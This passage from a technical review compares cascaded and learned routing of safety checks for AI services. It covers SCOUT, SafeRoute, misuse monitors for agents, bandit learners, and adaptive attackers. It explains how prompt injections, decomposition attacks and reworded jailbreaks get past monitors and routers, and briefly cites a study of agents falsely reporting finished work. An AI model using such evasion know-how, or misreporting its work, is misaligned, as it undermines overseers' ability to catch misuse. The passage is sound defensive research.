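| SCOUT, predicting from similar examples alone | 11.0% | 93.3% | 412 s |
| Majority vote of fast checks, no judge | 25.1% | 71.8% | 26 s |

SCOUT missed 16 of the 255 attacks, while the judge missed 30. Eight of the 14 additional attacks SCOUT caught were tool-misuse attacks, which the classifier detects better than the judge does. But SCOUT also blocked 14 of the 195 harmless items, while the judge blocked four. At these rates, if one item in 1,000 were an attack, SCOUT would catch 55 more attacks per million items than the judge and block about 51,000 more harmless items. Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify than this test, so the number of extra harmless items blocked would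 probably be lower, but an operator could still reasonably prefer the judge.

The store of labelled examples seems to matter less than the trained model that uses it. Cutting the store from 400 examples to 100 left the miss rate at 6.3% on average. Ignoring the similar examples in the vote led to only two more missed attacks, while removing the model's predictions led to seven more. These counts are small, and Zhang and colleagues chose the 87.5% threshold and the 0.6 weight using the same 450 items, which makes SCOUT's results look somewhat better than they should. Adding two checks to the fast pool raised the miss rate to 10.2%, although more harmless items passed.

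SCOUT also called the judge often, on 57% of all items and about 59% of the harmless items that contained no instructions. At that rate, a service with mostly harmless traffic would save far less than with Anthropic's probe, which escalates 5.5%.

Tests on other collections are a fairer guide because the researchers left SCOUT's settings unchanged. On 1,000 items from BIPIA, a set of prompt injections in emails, web pages and other documents, SCOUT beat the GPT-4o judge on every measure. It missed 2.6% of attacks, compared with 4.4% for the judge, passed 96.8% of harmless items, compared with 83.2%, and took 309 seconds, compared with 1,654.

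IHEval was harder. Its attacks are conflicts between instructions from different sources, such as the operator and the user, and most of the fast checks did little better than guessing. SCOUT missed 13.8% of these attacks, while GPT-4o alone missed 0.8%. GPT-4o would therefore have flagged nearly all the attacks SCOUT missed if SCOUT had called it. But SCOUT passed 82.6% of harmless items, compared with 62.6% for GPT-4o alone, and was more accurate overall. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SCOUT called the judge more often and missed slightly fewer attacks than GPT-5.1 alone.

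### Predicting when the larger model will help

*SafeRoute* deals with a simpler choice, between the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Guard. Its router trains on examples labelled 1 if the small model is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. Examples labelled 1 are rare, so the researchers had another language model write seven paraphrases of each training example. The router takes the small model's internal state as input, which adds little computation.

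The usual alternative is to escalate to the large model when the small model is unsure. But the small model can be confidently wrong, and when it is unsure, the large model is sometimes wrong too. The researchers scored both methods by F1, which combines precision (the share of escalated items that needed the large model) and recall (the share of items needing the large model that the method escalated). SafeRoute averaged 0.50 across six test sets, and the uncertainty rule averaged 0.35. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the uncertainty rule scored higher, 0.42 to 0.35.

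An F1 of 0.50 is still low. If precision and recall are equal, half of the escalated items gain nothing from the large model, and half of the items that need it are never escalated. This is far from a perfect router, which would use the large model on only 5% of items.

### Cost and detection under a fixed budget

A check on an AI agent may have to read a conversation of dozens of messages, so its cost depends on how much it reads and how often. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them prompted LLMs, on about 6,200 simulated conversations. Some contain prompt injections. Others contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent. The cost of monitoring one conversation is

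input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written × samples per score,

with both token counts added up over every point at which the monitor gives a score.

Suppose a conversation has 70 messages of 100 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 7,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after each message reads 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 70) = 248,500 tokens, about 35 times as many.

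Pramod and colleagues compared detection rates with a limit of 10% on harmless conversations flagged. These are the results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Decomposition attacks caught | Prompt injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | The agent's action | 78% | 82% |
| Whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks | 96% | Can't meet the limit |
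| Whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 99.7% |

In the injection test, even the harmless conversations contain a malicious instruction, which the agent ignores. The monitor that rated intent gave 63% of these harmless conversations its top score, and no threshold can separate conversations with the same score. Rating the agent's action instead solved the problem without the monitor having to read any more text.

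More computation doesn't always improve a check. Asking Gemma 4 to reason step by step made its output 49 to 80 times as long and made it slightly better at separating harmful conversations from harmless ones. For Qwen3.6, a model from Alibaba, the same change made the output 38 to 113 times as long and the separation slightly worse. An operator who counted live detections could easily miss the decline, because a worse monitor may flag more conversations.

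A 10% limit would suit a first stage that escalates, but it is far too loose for a check that blocks. Setting a threshold also takes many harmless examples. In one analysis, researchers set thresholds for decomposition attacks using 58 harmless conversations and aimed for 10% false positives. On the remaining conversations, the false-positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 13%. The monitor with the 1.3% rate caught only 54% of the attacks, compared with 86% at a better threshold. An operator aiming for Anthropic's 0.05% would need 20,000 harmless examples to expect even ten false positives.

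### When the examples fall behind the attacks

Labelled examples describe attacks that somebody has already thought of. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model directly to label items as attacks or harmless. On their own test it missed only 2.4% of attacks, fewer than SCOUT did, so an operator with only that test would have chosen it. On the three outside collections it missed between 53% and 75%.

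Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on attacks unlike the training data. They trained the two probes below without any very long inputs, then measured how many attacks each one missed.

| Attacks | Simple linear probe | Probe chosen for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Requests buried in very long inputs | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Requests spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
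| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Requests rewritten as stories by an LLM | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The simple probe looks acceptable on short requests but is almost useless on long ones. A better design fixed the problem with long requests but not the one with rewritten requests, and the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Developers can respond by updating the examples. Anthropic can revise its constitution and generate new training data. To cover a new kind of attack, SCOUT needs new labelled examples and one run of each check on them, while SafeRoute would probably need retraining. New examples should come from red-teaming and outside research as well as live detections, because detections alone would include only attacks that the checks already catch.

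To tell when a refresh is due, Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators watch the share of items sent to the judge, which they can measure without labels, and run a new labelled test if there is a lasting shift. This should work for broad changes in traffic, but a hundred attacks among ten million items would barely change the share.

### When attackers write what the router reads

A cascade or router chooses which checks to run based on the item, which the attacker wrote. An attack can therefore succeed by getting past the first, low-compute check alone. Suppose that check fails to escalate 10% of attacks, a second check that uses more compute misses 10% of those it sees, and the errors are independent. The cascade misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19% of attacks. Running both checks on every item and blocking if either flags it would miss 1%, but would produce more false positives and use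 more compute.

With SCOUT, an attacker could try to make the invoice email resemble examples on which the keyword rules were right and the classifier was wrong, so that only the rules vote. Nobody knows how hard this is, since Zhang and colleagues didn't test such attacks. The evidence for fixed cascades is better, because Anthropic's red-teamers attacked the whole system and could adjust their approach after each attempt.

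Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark is not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary. In a small trial, they had an LLM rewrite 40 stored conversations of each type, with up to five tries and feedback on why the monitor had flagged the previous try. At the 10% limit, the monitor that read everything and rated the agent's action caught all the rewritten injections and missed one of the rewritten decomposition attacks. That is a good sign for the monitor, but the trial did not include a router.

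One safeguard is to audit a random sample of what the lightweight stage passes, as suggested for the mailbox assistant, because attackers can't influence which items are selected. In a cascade that escalates 5.5% of traffic, sending a random 1% of the rest to the compute-intensive check would increase that check's workload by about 17%. At that rate, audits do little to stop a particular attacker, who has a 90% chance of making ten attempts without being audited.

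When attacks are rare, audits also produce many false alarms for each attack they find. Suppose that ten million exchanges a day include 100 attacks that the probe always misses. The audits would cover about one of these attacks and 94,500 other exchanges a day. If the costly check wrongly flags 0.1% of those other exchanges, staff would have to look through about 95 false alarms to find the one attack.

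Another safeguard is a minimum set of checks that run on every item, whatever the router predicts. For the three-check service, this takes no extra time, because SCOUT's small model needs 25 ms per item and the rules and the classifier together need 21 ms. The service could run the rules and the classifier on every email and call the judge whenever either one flags something. The router could then add calls to the judge but could not prevent a call triggered by a flag.

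This rule would still let the invoice email through, because the classifier flags it but the judge then passes it. To stop the email, the operator would have to let the classifier block emails by itself above a threshold score, and use labelled harmless emails to set that threshold so that false positives are rare.

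## First disputed point: what detections can and cannot teach

The greedy rule and the adversarial bandits learn from live detections, while game-theoretic schedules and labelled tests mostly don't use them. Which approach is better depends partly on how much can be learned from a log of detections, even before an attacker tries to distort it.

A check can detect something only when it runs. Suppose the classifier and the judge would each flag 1% of emails, and that a service runs the classifier on 90,000 emails and the judge on 10,000. The log will contain about 900 detections by the classifier and 100 by the judge. A learner that compares these totals will run the judge less often, which widens the gap.

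Dividing detections by runs gives 1% for both checks and removes this bias. But a rate based on few runs can be badly wrong. A judge that flags 1% of emails has a 37% chance of flagging none of the first 100 it sees. If the learner then stops running the judge, its recorded rate stays at zero.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the problem with totals in software that uses records of past crimes to decide where to send police. Their simplest model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled A or B for the area where the crime happened. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area on the label. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball with that label. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to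 match its share of crime.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The urn changes only on days with a discovery, when the probability that the new ball is an A equals A's current share of the urn. If 60% of the balls are As, then on average 60% of the new ones will be too, so the share has no tendency to return to 50%. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up, so the share eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on early luck.

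If the urn starts with one A and one B, the first two additions are both As with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both Bs with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. After any number of additions, every possible split is equally likely. Starting with more balls reduces the role of luck, but the split then stays close to where it started. In the Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Even if crime were equally common in both, an urn that started with those numbers would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first area. In general, the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls.

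Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With equal numbers of balls in the urn, the next ball added is a B with probability 0.055/0.105, or 52.4%. Once B has 52.4% of the urn, that probability rises to 54.8%. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn rises toward 100%. In the limit, area A gets no patrols even though it has 48% of the crime.

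The urn approaches that limit very slowly. The number of B balls grows roughly as the number of A balls to the power 1.1, so going from an even split to nine Bs for every A takes about a 3.5-billion-fold increase in the number of As. With rates this close, early luck will matter more in practice. If the system discards old records, the process can go much faster because the urn stays small. Chance can then remove the last ball with a given label, after which the officer never visits that area again. A learner that counts raw detections in a sliding window has the same weakness.

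### How far the comparison with checks holds

For a service that can run one check per email, each area in the urn model corresponds to a check, each patrol to running a check, and each recorded crime to a detection. The model then describes a learner that picks each check with a probability proportional to its total past detections. UCB1, Thompson sampling and A-Greedy use detection rates instead, and Exp3 divides each reward by the probability of running the check. The urn model is therefore a good argument against ranking checks by total detections, but a weak one against bandit algorithms.

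The goals differ as well. Police who stop visiting A abandon the people who live there, but a service that sends every email to the check with the 11% rate may be doing the right thing if both checks catch equally serious attacks and the rates stay fixed. An arbitrary split between two equally good checks may also do no harm. Neglecting a check does harm when the checks catch different attacks, because anything that only the neglected check catches gets through. It also does harm when the traffic changes and the neglected check becomes the better one.

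A service can run two checks on the same email, whereas an officer can't patrol two areas at once, so the service can fill in its missing data more easily. But Ensign and colleagues assume that every recorded crime is real, whereas checks also produce false positives.

### Independent reports and the correction

Police also learn of crimes from residents, whose calls arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that these reports have weight w in the data and discoveries on patrol have weight 1 − w. If x is A's share of the urn, the average daily additions are

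A: (1 − w) × 0.10 × x + w × 0.10

B: (1 − w) × 0.11 × (1 − x) + w × 0.11.

The urn settles where A's share of the additions equals x. Solving for x gives these results, which compare with a true share of 48%:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

Even a few independent reports prevent the worst outcome, though some bias remains as long as discoveries are counted at all. The calculation assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven.

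Reports to online services are uneven too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation at Pinterest between confirmed user reports and how often people saw content that broke the rules. Some users don't report such content because they were looking for it. Someone who has jailbroken a chatbot has even less reason to report it. Reports should work better for prompt injection, where the user is the victim, if the user notices the attack.

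Ensign and colleagues correct the bias by discarding some discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. New A balls then arrive at 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate, and new B balls at 0.1 × 0.9 times B's. Both factors are 0.09, so the system adds balls in proportion to the true crime rates. Dividing each discovery by the probability of the patrol, as Exp3 does with rewards, removes the same bias and keeps all the data. If the crime rates are equal, discarding keeps only 18% of discoveries under a 90/10 split and 2% under a 99/1 split. But it works with software that the operator can't modify, because it changes only the inputs.

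The researchers tested the correction in simulations of Oakland, with crime rates based on estimates of drug use. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents to the area with the second most, and then to a randomly chosen area. The correct share of patrols for the busiest area was 56.7% in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day and the urn counted only discoveries, 1,000 runs of 1,000 days converged on sending every patrol to the busiest area. Equally weighted reports reduced the error but didn't remove it. The corrected urn appeared to approach the right shares.

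A simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, gave messier results. Its forecasts varied widely across 300 one-year runs. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right share but were still noisy.

### Four faults in a log of detections

Besides lacking verdicts from checks that didn't run, a log of detections attributes each detection to whichever check fires first, counts false positives as successes, and omits attacks that every check missed.

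The credit problem comes from overlap. Suppose 120 attacks arrive. Both the classifier and the judge would flag 80 of them, the classifier alone would flag another 20, and the judge alone would flag the remaining 20. In a full sequence with the classifier first, the log shows 100 detections by the classifier and 20 by the judge. With the judge first, these numbers are reversed. The checks are equally good, and removing either one would let through 20 attacks. The log correctly shows what the later check adds in its current position, but understates how good that check is.

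False positives can reverse a ranking of checks. Suppose a million emails include 100 attacks. One check catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless emails, making about 190 detections in total. Another catches 40 and wrongly flags 0.1%, making about 1,040. A learner that counts detections will score the worse check more than five times as high.

A check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, can be high in a test and very low in use. As Pramod and colleagues point out, precision depends on how common attacks are, and benchmarks contain far more of them than real traffic does. A check that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items has a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half attacks. If only one request in 100,000 is an attack, fewer than one in 1,000 of the same check's flags are correct.

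*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives an example from a related task, detecting when AI agents wrongly report that they have finished their work. When each method flagged 10% of the records, a small statistical detector found 72% of these failures and the strongest LLM judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, and each method caught some failures that the other missed.

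Attacks that every check misses are the hardest to learn from, because they look like ordinary traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that customers are the main source for discovering requests on harmful topics missing from a guardrail's training data. In one example, a bank noticed requests for help with gambling that the guardrail had let through. A second classifier that searches for such gaps can't find attacks that it also misses.

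The system in that paper, which runs at the security company Sangfor, instead looks for conversations that differ in meaning from its training data. It measures the average distance from each conversation to its ten nearest training examples, then keeps the unusually distant conversations and groups them. Staff review a group once it reaches 30 conversations. This can uncover misuse that no check flags, but a rare attack may never form a group of 30.

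### What each remedy repairs

Importance weighting divides each detection by the probability that the check would run. Profiling runs, which A-Greedy uses on a small sample of blocked items, show which other checks would have fired. An operator can also plant known attacks in the traffic and see what happens to them, or ask people to review a random sample of all items.

| Fault | Importance weighting | Profiling runs | Planted attacks | Random human review |
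|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks not run | Repairs it if every check has some chance of running | Repair it for blocked items | Repair it if all checks run on them | Repairs it only if all checks run on the sample |
| Credit to the first check that fires | Repairs it only if the order is random | Repair it | Repair it if all checks run on them | Repairs it only if all checks run on the sample |
| False positives counted as successes | No help | No help | Help only with planted harmless items | Repairs it |
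| Misses that nobody sees | No help | No help | Reveal misses of known attacks | Reveals them, but slowly when attacks are rare |

No single remedy is enough. Importance weighting and profiling make the record of detections more complete, but can't show whether a detection was correct. Planted attacks come with correct answers and test the whole system, including its time limit and router. But like other labelled examples, they can't show how common an attack is or reveal unfamiliar kinds of attack.

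Because profiling runs cover only blocked items, a service with a budget would also have to profile a random sample of the emails it lets through. This would reveal attacks missed by the checks that ran, but only if another check catches them.

Random human review covers all four faults if every check also runs on the reviewed items, but it takes an impractical number of reviews when attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Dobi and colleagues reduce the work at Pinterest by sampling risky content more often. They add a small constant to each item's risk score, multiply the sum by the item's views, and sample items in proportion to the result. The constant gives every item some chance of selection, and dividing each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection removes the bias toward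 risky items. An LLM labels the sample, and people check a random subset of the labels.

Risk-weighted sampling raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the risk scores can widen the margin of error. In a simulation, raising the scores to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few items with low scores then carried very large weights. For a safety service, an attack that every check scores as harmless is one of those items. Risk-weighted sampling therefore saves the most work on attacks that the checks already partly detect.

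The labels need checking too. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. Let r be the share of violations that the LLM catches and f the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags. A standard correction is

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

With a measured share of 0.19%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the true share is 0.10%. If f is really 0.15%, the true share is only 0.04%, so underestimating f by just 0.05 percentage points can more than double the estimate.

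### Apple tasting: learning only from what gets a closer look

Most services can't review a random sample of everything, but staff may review what the checks flag. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) studied learning from this kind of feedback in *Apple tasting*. A learner inspects apples one at a time, decides whether to taste or discard each one, and finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. When staff review flagged emails, flagging corresponds to tasting. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Apple Tasting* that a spam filter gets feedback mostly from the emails it lets through, because people seldom check what it has removed.

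Start with a learner that always finds out the right answer and makes at most F false alarms and M misses. Long and colleagues convert it into a learner that gets answers only for the emails it flags. Over T emails, the converted learner makes on average at most

F + 2√(T × M)

mistakes. The square root reflects the cost of exploring. Suppose that the learner flags a random share p of the emails it would otherwise pass. This causes up to pT needless reviews. Each attack that it would otherwise miss gets a review only with probability p, so about 1/p of them arrive for each one it learns from. With M such lessons to learn, the total is about pT + M/p. The best choice is p = √(M/T), which gives 2√(TM).

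If F and M are both 10 and a million emails arrive, p is about 0.3% and the limit is about 6,300 mistakes, compared with 20 under full feedback. If only ten of those emails are attacks, a service that never flagged anything would make ten mistakes. The guarantee is therefore of little use when attacks are rare, unless a miss counts for much more than a needless review.

*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains that apple tasting is still an "easy" problem in the terms of learning theory, because regret need grow only with √T, where T is the number of rounds. Raman and colleagues prove a similar rate when the labels are noisy. According to *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, the learner doesn't have to randomise, though it may make somewhat more mistakes if it doesn't. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose which item to judge next, much as staff can with a backlog of alerts.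 All of these results require that a closer look at an item reveals the truth about it.

### Choosing checks without any labels

Sometimes nobody finds out whether a verdict was right. Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama (2016), in *Sequential Learning without Feedback*, give the example of airport security, where passengers and bags go through inexpensive tests before costlier ones. In their model, the tests run in a fixed order from least to most accurate. The learner decides where to stop and relies on the last verdict. Each test it runs and each wrong answer adds to its loss, but it sees only the verdicts, so it can never count its errors.

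Suppose that the classifier and the judge disagree on 10% of emails, and that the judge is worth running only if it prevents more than five errors per 100 emails. If the judge is right in every disagreement, it prevents ten errors per 100 emails and is worth running. If it is right in only six of the ten disagreements, it prevents six errors but adds four, and the net reduction of two is too small to justify running it. The logs look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to determine whether the judge is worth running.

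Some problems are still solvable, because of the following identity:

reduction in errors = rate of disagreement − 2 × rate at which the earlier check is right and the later one wrong.

The later check can never prevent more errors than there are disagreements. If it costs more than that, the learner can safely skip it. Hanawal and colleagues turn this into a condition called weak dominance. Let C(i) be the total cost of running the checks up to i. If i is the best place to stop, then for every later check j,

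C(j) − C(i) > probability that i and j disagree.

Weak dominance holds automatically when the last check is the best place to stop, because no later checks exist. Under weak dominance, a learner can estimate how often the checks disagree and run a later one when the rate of disagreement is at least the extra cost. This rule fails when a check costs more than it saves but no more than the rate of disagreement, as in the example where the judge prevents two errors, costs five and disagrees on ten.

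Hanawal and colleagues originally allowed the two sides of the condition to be equal. *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and colleagues, 2019) showed that this doesn't work, since no finite amount of data can distinguish exact equality from a slightly higher rate of disagreement. It also proved that learning is impossible in general for any wider class of problems. Within the class, the regret of the paper's algorithm grows at most roughly as T^(2/3). This bound improves to √T under strong dominance, where every later check is right whenever an earlier one is.

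In one simulated case, the condition fails. The second check is wrong 10% of the time and the third 5%. The extra burden of running the third is set equal to 11 errors per 100 items, so it isn't worth running. But the two checks disagree on at least 11% of items, and the algorithm still selects the third.

Strong dominance doesn't hold for the mailbox assistant's checks, because the judge passed nine tool-misuse attacks that the classifier caught. Across Zhang and colleagues' whole test, the judge's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the classifier's, and those nine cases mean the two disagreed on at least 24% of items. If running the judge cost the equivalent of 22 errors per 100 emails, a learner without labels would wrongly choose to run it. Hanawal and colleagues found similar exceptions in medical data. On a diabetes dataset, a classifier with access to more tests cut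 the error rate from 32% to 23%, but for 6.5% of patients it was wrong where the simpler classifier was right.

The method is less useful for safety on live traffic. When attacks are rare, nearly all disagreements between checks concern harmless items, so they mostly show which check raises more false alarms. An attack that both checks miss produces no disagreement, so the method can't learn from it.

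### The price of exploring for rare attacks

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a certain kind of attack, and only one check recognises it but never misses it. Ten million requests then contain 100 such attacks on average. If the check runs on a random 1% of traffic, it catches one of them on average, and the other 99 get through.

| Share of traffic the check sees | Requests per detection | Attacks that get through per detection |
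|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 999 |
| 1% | 10 million | 99 |
| 10% | 1 million | 9 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0 |

In every row, each detection takes 100,000 runs of the check, or about 42 hours of computing for a judge that takes 1,500 ms. Running the check on more traffic brings the detection sooner and lets fewer attacks through in the meantime, without increasing the number of runs per detection. If the check also flags 0.1% of harmless requests, each real detection comes with about 100 false ones.

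One detection isn't enough to estimate a rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) says that an event with a probability of one in 100,000 needs roughly a million samples. If exploration uses 1% of requests, collecting a million samples takes 100 million requests. The paper's method needs fewer samples because it concentrates on partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. This works when researchers generate the answers themselves, but a service can't choose which requests people send.

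Importance weighting doesn't solve this problem, because its estimates are correct on average but any single one is nearly useless. At 1% exploration, it counts each detection as 100 attacks. If 10 million requests contain about 100 attacks, the estimate has a 37% chance of being zero, a 37% chance of being 100 and a 26% chance of being 200 or more.

### Severity and minimum run rates

A learner that counts every detection equally will favour checks that catch common attacks. Suppose a spam check fires on 1% of requests and a weapons check on one in 100,000. The spam check then scores 1,000 times higher. If a spam detection instead earns one point and a weapons detection earns 10,000, the weapons check scores ten times higher.

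Large content platforms already take severity into account. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Meta ranks posts awaiting human review by their predicted severity, the number of views they are likely to get and the time a review takes. A bandit algorithm combines the scores of several models to estimate severity, and gives a bonus to posts whose severity is uncertain so that reviewers see more of them. The reviewers' judgments then improve the estimates.

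This human judgment is essential because severity weights also magnify the effect of false positives. If the weapons check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and each flag earns 10,000 points, it gets about 100 times as many points from false alarms as from real attacks. So a service should award points only after a person has confirmed the detection.

Severity also affects how much to explore. In the apple-tasting calculation, if a miss is as bad as c needless reviews, the best share of passed emails to flag at random becomes √(cM/T). When a miss is 100 times as bad, the share rises from about 0.3% to 3%. But weighting detections by severity can't help a check that has made none, because its weighted total is still zero.

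A guaranteed minimum run rate prevents a check from disappearing this way. Exp3 and Pinterest's sampling both have one built in, but a single minimum for all checks makes little sense when the attacks differ so much in severity. An operator could instead set each check's minimum according to how many successful attacks of that kind it could tolerate before detecting one. With a minimum of 1%, an average of 99 attacks get through before the first is detected. That may be acceptable for spam. If even one success would do serious harm, the check has to run on everything, and its place shouldn't depend on a learning algorithm.

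The decision to drop a check should also depend on the amount of evidence. *LiSA* applies a similar principle to rules it learns from user reports. It scores each rule using a low estimate from the range of plausible values for the rule's accuracy. If that estimate is the 5th percentile, a rule that was right in its only case scores 22%, while a rule that was right in 20 out of 20 cases scores 87%.

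When a check has found nothing, it is cautious to use a high estimate of its detection rate. After n runs without a detection, an operator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at that confidence takes 300,000 runs, or 30 million requests if the check runs on 1% of traffic.

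## Second disputed point: what low regret guarantees when the attacker reacts

If a service found out after every email whether its verdict was right, that would solve most of the problems with the log, and Exp3's guarantee of low regret would hold. But regret is calculated as if the attacker would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. When the attacker reacts, a learner can therefore have no regret and still do much worse than it could have done.

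Arora and colleagues point out that the comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the learner makes different choices but the attacker still reacts to the original ones. In the earlier example, the learner made 30 detections and the classifier alone would have made 42. The figure of 42 is based on the assumption that attackers would not have noticed a service running the classifier on every email. If they had noticed, they could have switched to hidden attacks, and the classifier might have caught only 20.

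An algorithm can also keep its regret low by prompting attacks that the alternatives would miss too. Suppose that whenever the service runs only the keyword rules, attackers respond with an attack that no check catches. If the service keeps running only those rules, it catches nothing, but its regret stays at zero because no other check would have caught anything on those emails either.

### The speeding game

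*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which low regret leads to a bad result. Each day, a police chief in a tourist town chooses whether to inspect the roads heavily or lightly, and drivers choose whether to speed.

| Inspection | Drivers | Payoff to police | Payoff to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Speed | 0.19 | 0 |
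| Heavy | Obey | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Light | Speed | 0.20 | 1 |
| Light | Obey | 1 | 0.80 |

Light inspection gives the police a higher payoff whatever the drivers do, so any algorithm with low regret must end up choosing it nearly every day. Drivers then get 1 by speeding and 0.80 by obeying, so they speed, and the police get 0.20 a day.

Now suppose that the police commit to heavy inspection on a random share q of days, and that drivers know q but not which days will be heavy. Speeding gives a driver 1 − q on average, so it stops paying once q reaches 20%. The police then earn

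0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94.

If the police inspect heavily on exactly 20% of days, drivers are indifferent between obeying and disobeying, and Blocki and colleagues assume that they obey. Inspecting heavily on 21% of days would make obeying the better choice for drivers and leave the police only 0.003 a day worse off.

| Policy | Drivers | Payoff per day | Regret over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
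| Always light | Speed | 0.20 | 0 |
| Heavy on 20% of days | Obey | 0.94 | 60 |

Regret ranks these policies in the wrong order. The better policy earned 940 points, but light inspection every day would have earned 1,000 if drivers had still obeyed, so the better policy has a regret of 60 that keeps growing. This calculation ignores that drivers obey because of the days of heavy inspection. If they sped no matter what the police did, light inspection would be the right choice and regret would be a good guide.

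An LLM judge can deter attackers, as heavy inspection does. If attackers stay away because they know the judge runs often, the judge detects nothing, and a learner that weighs detections against running costs will drop it.

### Policy regret

Policy regret corrects the comparison by counting how the attacker would have reacted. Let r(t; c(1), …, c(t)) be the reward in round t if the learner's choices so far are c(1), …, c(t), and let I(t) be what the learner really chose. Summing over all rounds t, and averaging over the learner's random draws,

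ordinary regret = max over i of Σ r(t; I(1), …, I(t−1), i) − Σ r(t; I(1), …, I(t))

policy regret = max over i of Σ r(t; i, …, i) − Σ r(t; I(1), …, I(t)).

Ordinary regret compares the learner's results with what an alternative choice would have achieved in each round, given the same history. Policy regret also accounts for how the attacker would have reacted if the learner had made the alternative choices from the start. The two are equal if the attacker is oblivious, meaning that its behavior doesn't depend on the learner's earlier choices.

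In the speeding game, heavy inspection every day would make drivers obey and earn the police 0.70 a day. Always inspecting lightly therefore has a policy regret of about 500 over 1,000 days. It falls 740 short of the 20% schedule, which earns 0.94 a day, but policy regret doesn't capture this full shortfall because this definition compares the learner only with single choices, not with random schedules.

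No algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the attacker can react to any past choice. Arora and colleagues prove this with an attacker that reacts only to the learner's first choice. Let y be the option the learner is most likely to pick first, with probability p. From the second round on, every option earns nothing if the learner picked y first, and one point per round otherwise. Always picking some other option would have earned a point in every later round, so the learner's expected policy regret over n rounds is at least p × (n − 1). With three options, p is at least one third, so that regret is at least 3,333 over 10,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is zero, because all the options pay the same in any given round.

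Few attackers would behave like this, but in practice a single early choice can have consequences that no later choice can undo, such as letting somebody publish the instructions that a check was meant to stop.

The paper also describes an attack on Exp3. The attacker runs a copy of the algorithm and sets each option's chance of missing equal to the probability that Exp3 will pick it. Whichever option Exp3 favours then misses more often, which pushes the probabilities toward equality. With three checks, Exp3 misses at least a third of the attacks however long it runs. A service that always ran the same check would do much better, because the attacker's copy would keep lowering that check's probability, and with it the check's chance of missing. A competent attacker would soon notice that the copy no longer matched the service, so the example is better evidence about the limits of the guarantee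 than about likely attacks.

### Attackers with limited memory

Guarantees become possible again if the attacker's memory is limited, so that the reward in each round depends only on the learner's current choice and the m choices before it. The learner can then work in batches, running one option τ times in a row and updating once on the average result. The first m rounds of each batch may still reflect the attacker's reaction to the previous option. After that, the attacker remembers only the current option, so the results show what that option would earn if the service always used it.

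If R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret bound for J rounds against an adaptive attacker, its policy regret over T rounds is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + T × m/τ + τ.

With longer batches, the attacker's reactions are outdated in a smaller share of rounds, but the learner makes fewer updates. With the best batch length, Exp3's policy regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The table applies the bound to two options and a million attacks.

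| Choices the attacker remembers | Best batch length | Extra misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 3,100 |
| 10 | about 350 | about 87,000 |
| 100 | about 1,600 | about 189,000 |
| 1,000 | about 7,400 | about 411,000 |

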